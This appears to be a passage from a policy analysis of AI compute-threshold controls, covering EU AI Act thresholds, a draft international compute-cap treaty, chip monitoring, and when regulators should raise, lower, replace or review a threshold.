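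Key strength can also be measured exactly, in bits. A 57-bit key takes twice as many guesses as a 56-bit one, and a readable message proves that the key has been found. AI capability has no agreed unit, and whether one model has matched another may depend on the test. In this respect AI controls are closer to the supercomputer limits, where officials argued over what MTOPS measured and which machines counted as available.

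People who depend on encryption can also respond to cheaper computing by using longer keys. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies an attacker's work by 2⁷² with little extra work for the user, though it doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. A government that depends on an AI control can lower a training threshold or restrict more chips, but it can't make an existing capability harder to build.

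Lenstra and Verheul left sudden failures out of their method by considering only encryption systems they thought unlikely to fail that way. One such failure came in the 1980s, when a new attack broke a popular family of systems based on the knapsack problem. Nobody could have predicted the date from trends in computing. The comparable event for AI is the release of open weights, which happens every few months.

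## Choosing whether to keep, move or replace the control

When a control will be useful for only another year or two, the government that relies on it can raise the limit, lower it, measure something else, or keep the limit and use the remaining time to prepare. The right choice depends on the control's purpose. For example, a government would raise a compute threshold if it wanted to monitor the leading developers, but lower it if it were worried about biological weapons.

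### Raising the line to follow the frontier

A threshold meant to identify the leading developers has to rise as training runs grow. The European Commission can change the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP through a delegated act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that this form of secondary legislation doesn't need full approval from the European Parliament. In the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the Commission should act when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". That favours a threshold that follows the frontier, but doesn't rule out a lower one.

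The figure dates from 2023 and was still 10²⁵ in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu in early September 2026. Bertuzzi describes the question as an early test of whether EU rules can be both adaptable and predictable. A developer that plans a large training run months ahead needs predictable rules to know which duties will apply when the run finishes.

An automatic rule would make changes faster and easier to predict. For example, a law could use the threshold that Kumar and Manning examined, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. But the regulator would have to know how much compute that run used, which developers often keep secret, and one wasteful run would raise the threshold for everyone.

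A rising line also lets each capability escape sooner. Suppose that the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold. A capability that first appears in the largest run starts at ten times the line, and the gap closes by a factor of 50 a year:

ln(10) / ln(5 × 10) ≈ 0.59 years

Raising the threshold would let a developer build the capability without crossing it after seven months instead of a year. Raising it therefore makes sense only if the older capabilities are fairly harmless or another measure deals with them.

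### Lowering the line to follow a fixed danger

A compute threshold that marks a dangerous capability has to come down over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel could use a broad set of capability tests to decide how far. Whenever a model reached an existing level of performance with less compute than the previous record, the panel could lower the threshold. The tests would only need to measure how much less compute the same performance now takes, so they wouldn't have to detect every danger.

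Alibaba's models show how such a rule might work. Qwen3-30B-A3B roughly matched Qwen2.5-72B with 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴. If the panel had lowered a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same proportion, the new threshold would have been about 9 × 10²³. That would have been an elevenfold cut in under eight months, based on a single pair of models. A wrong compute estimate or a model tuned to the tests could cause an equally large change by mistake.

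The rule also takes effect too late to cover the model that triggers it. The proposal calls for a substantial safety margin, but even a tenfold margin, which would have set the threshold at 10²⁴ from the start, would not have covered Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### A treaty that also restricts research

Some researchers want a low compute limit that applies everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, is a much fuller draft. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely.

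| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Other training | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in declared facilities open to inspectors |

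Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times the compute that the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had used more than that. Under the limit, people could still run these models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose the figure to leave some room for better algorithms, and describe their numbers as best guesses.

The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. With 16 H100s, a secret project would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the largest permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. If it fell tenfold a year, this would take a little over 14 months. Inspectors would struggle to find violations well before then. Scher and colleagues think clusters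 of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

The draft treaty would therefore restrict research that lowers the compute requirement. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many sites, and more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The draft gives three reasons. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning. The Transformer, for example, reduced the compute needed about 7.2-fold at once, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. And an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

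Slowing research could extend the life of the cap considerably. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the treaty's upper line:

| Fall in required compute per year | Time until the capability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10× | 2.0 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 1.5× | 11.4 years |

Limits on chips alone would not slow research this much. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study would have been possible with eight H100s, and the treaty would let anyone own twice that many without inspection.

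### What the treaty would cost and how it could fail

Verifying a ban on research means monitoring people as well as machines. Each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, follow their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Monitoring a group that size is conceivable, but tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

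Barnett describes several ways the research ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Even a state with no secret programme needs some way to convince its rivals that it has none. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviews with humans will reveal much less.

Remote monitoring of chips isn't ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found in 2024 that the vast majority of technical methods needed years of development, though inspectors with physical access could often take their place. One fairly simple method is to connect groups of chips with slow cables, which can carry a model's answers but not the far larger amounts of data that training requires.

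The procedure for changing the lines also has a weakness. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a line immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so a disagreement between them would restore the higher line even if the capability had become cheaper to build. It would be safer to keep the lower line in force until both countries agreed to raise it.

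Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing, although they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to the full treaty in stages. One country can't get the same result alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in just around six months.

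### Replacing training compute with another measure

A regulator can also keep the compute threshold where it is and change what triggers the duties. The obvious candidate is capability, since that is what the control is meant to address. EU law already lets the Commission use benchmarks and other technical evidence to apply the stricter rules to a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

That power is useful only if officials decide what evidence is enough. But according to LexisNexis, the internal note that prioritized a review of the threshold for 2026 also lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold without clear criteria for the models below it, it will lose coverage that the capability test was supposed to provide.

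Test results can trigger duties about releasing a model, but they come too late to decide whether a training run may start. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities than compute, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Barnett adds that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

Another approach is to regulate developers according to their revenue or spending, as California partly does. Such a rule can cover everything a large company builds, including small models below a compute threshold. For example, Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, but its Qwen3-30B-A3B model used less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold.

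A revenue test fails when a small developer can build the dangerous capability. Turning V3-Base into R1 cost $294,000 in chip rental, and no sensible revenue test would cover a group that could afford only that much.

The effect of a spending rule also depends on whether it covers a whole company or a single model. A company's total spending can grow for years, so it is a reasonable way to identify leaders. But the price of a given capability falls even faster than the compute it requires, because compute also gets cheaper. If the compute required falls tenfold a year and hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a capability that starts at ten times a fixed dollar limit drops below it in about ten and a half months, compared with a year for the equivalent FLOP limit. A per-model spending limit would therefore have a slightly shorter useful life than a compute limit.

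A law could apply its duties to any developer that met at least one of these triggers. That would close some gaps, but more developers would have to work out whether the law covered them, and regulators would have more to check.

### Keeping the line until a set review date

A threshold that still picks out the right models may be worth keeping for a while, particularly if it only selects models for testing. But the review should happen before the threshold is likely to expire, and officials need time to change the rule afterwards. A cautious review date follows from the fast end of the range for the catch-up rate:

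time until review = ln(*F* / threshold) / ln(50) − time needed to change the rule

Here *F* is the training compute the capability needs today, and 50 is the upper end of Ho's 80% interval. If his estimate is right, software progress has about a one-in-ten chance of bringing that compute below the threshold before the new rule takes effect.

For a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a threshold of 10²⁵, the first term, the time until the threshold expires, is about five months. If an amendment takes four months, the review has to start within a month. For a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, officials can wait eight months before starting the review. If they used the central tenfold rate instead, they could wait more than a year in the second case, but the threshold would then have about an even chance of expiring before the amendment was ready.

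A release of open weights or a new way to distil a model should trigger an immediate review, because the formula covers only gradual progress in software.

Officials can ignore a review date, just as the American government ignored advice to review its supercomputer limits every year. A law can discourage this by specifying what happens if nobody acts. Developers who dislike the threshold have a reason to delay the review if missing it makes the threshold lapse, but a reason to ask for the review if missing it cuts the threshold tenfold. The automatic cut could bring many harmless models under the control, though, so it suits light duties such as reporting better than expensive ones.

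### Using the time to prepare

Sometimes the best use of a short-lived control is to prepare for its end. Heim and Pilz want governments to make use of the head start that the largest developers have:

1. Leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and share worrying results with the government.
2. The government assesses what would happen if the capability spread to people who might misuse it.
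3. Developers use their stronger models to build defensive tools and provide them before weaker developers catch up.

Meanwhile, the leading developers would have to protect their models from theft and be careful about releasing them. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview followed a similar plan.

Whether this works depends on how long the defenders need. If an open-weight equivalent is likely to appear in 11 to 14 months, a software company that can repair its product in three months has enough time, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace old equipment does not, even if the repaired software is available much sooner. A government should therefore estimate how long the slowest important users will take, as well as how quickly developers can fix the flaws.

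The plan also depends on governments learning about the capability. Barnett warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. He proposes mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. These measures burden companies, but much less than a ban on large training runs would.

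Preparation has limits that better planning can't remove. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies will make attacks cheap and defence infeasible, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may first have a period when they can use AI to exploit unrepaired weaknesses. Heim and Pilz accept the first point. When a capability strongly favours attackers, they want governments to act early and, if necessary, tighten control over compute to delay its spread.

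### Whether governing the frontier is enough

The choice depends partly on where the danger lies, and people disagree about that. One view is that governments should concentrate on the largest developers, because these developers reach new capabilities first and can usually stay ahead. Heim and Pilz think that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar argument about chips with built-in monitoring. They expect malicious users to obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they don't think this would prevent the system from governing the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of serious international risk. On this view, a control can serve its main purpose even if it doesn't stop old capabilities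 from spreading.

Barnett focuses on dangers that are just as serious when someone else has a better model. He calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, can substantially help develop another system that does, or could be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, deleting it may not be enough, because nobody can prove to other countries that every copy is gone. Containing it would mean monitoring even small groups of chips that could run it.

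He also thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early, while restraint is still possible, instead of waiting for clearer evidence.

The two sides agree more than their policies suggest. Like Barnett, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, and their exception for attacks that are hard to defend against covers part of his concern. They differ mainly on how often a better model can protect people from a worse one, and on whether anyone will notice the exceptions in time.

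The case for governing the frontier is fairly good for software security, where a repaired flaw stays repaired, but much weaker for biological weapons. It may be weaker still for AI systems that can improve their successors, because the leading developer could be the source of the danger.

Barnett's argument about an invisible point of no return is a good reason for caution, but taken alone it would support almost any lower cap, so governments can't use it to choose a specific one. The treaty's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP was based on how models trained with that much compute behaved with mid-2025 algorithms. At a catch-up rate of tenfold a year, a training run of that size in late 2026 can produce what took about 10²⁵ FLOP when the draft appeared in November 2025. A government that accepts the argument for a cap therefore still has to retest the models it permits.

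Governments can take some steps before they settle the dispute. Barnett suggests tracking existing AI chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He also wants to keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. These measures wouldn't stop anyone's research now, and they would make a later cap easier to enforce. They would be less useful to a government that plans to rely only on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

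For a government that knows what its control is for and roughly how long it will last, the options compare as follows:

| Purpose of the control | Remaining life | Most suitable option |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the leading developers | Any | Raise the threshold with the largest training runs, or use the developer's revenue or total spending |
| Select models to test for a particular danger | Longer than it takes to change the rule, even at a fast catch-up rate | Keep the threshold and set a review date |
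| Select models to test for a particular danger | Too short to change the rule in time | Start lowering the threshold now, and use test results to bring in capable models below it |
| Give defenders time to prepare | Longer than the slowest important users need | Keep the restriction and give defenders early access |
| Give defenders time to prepare | Shorter than the slowest important users need | Protect the most important systems first, and try to delay the spread if defence is unlikely to work |
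| Prevent anyone from building a capability | Any, as long as nobody has built it | Agree on an international cap that falls over time, with chip monitoring and limits on research |
| Prevent anyone from building a capability | Expired | Monitor the chips that could run such a model, and prepare for the possibility that this fails |
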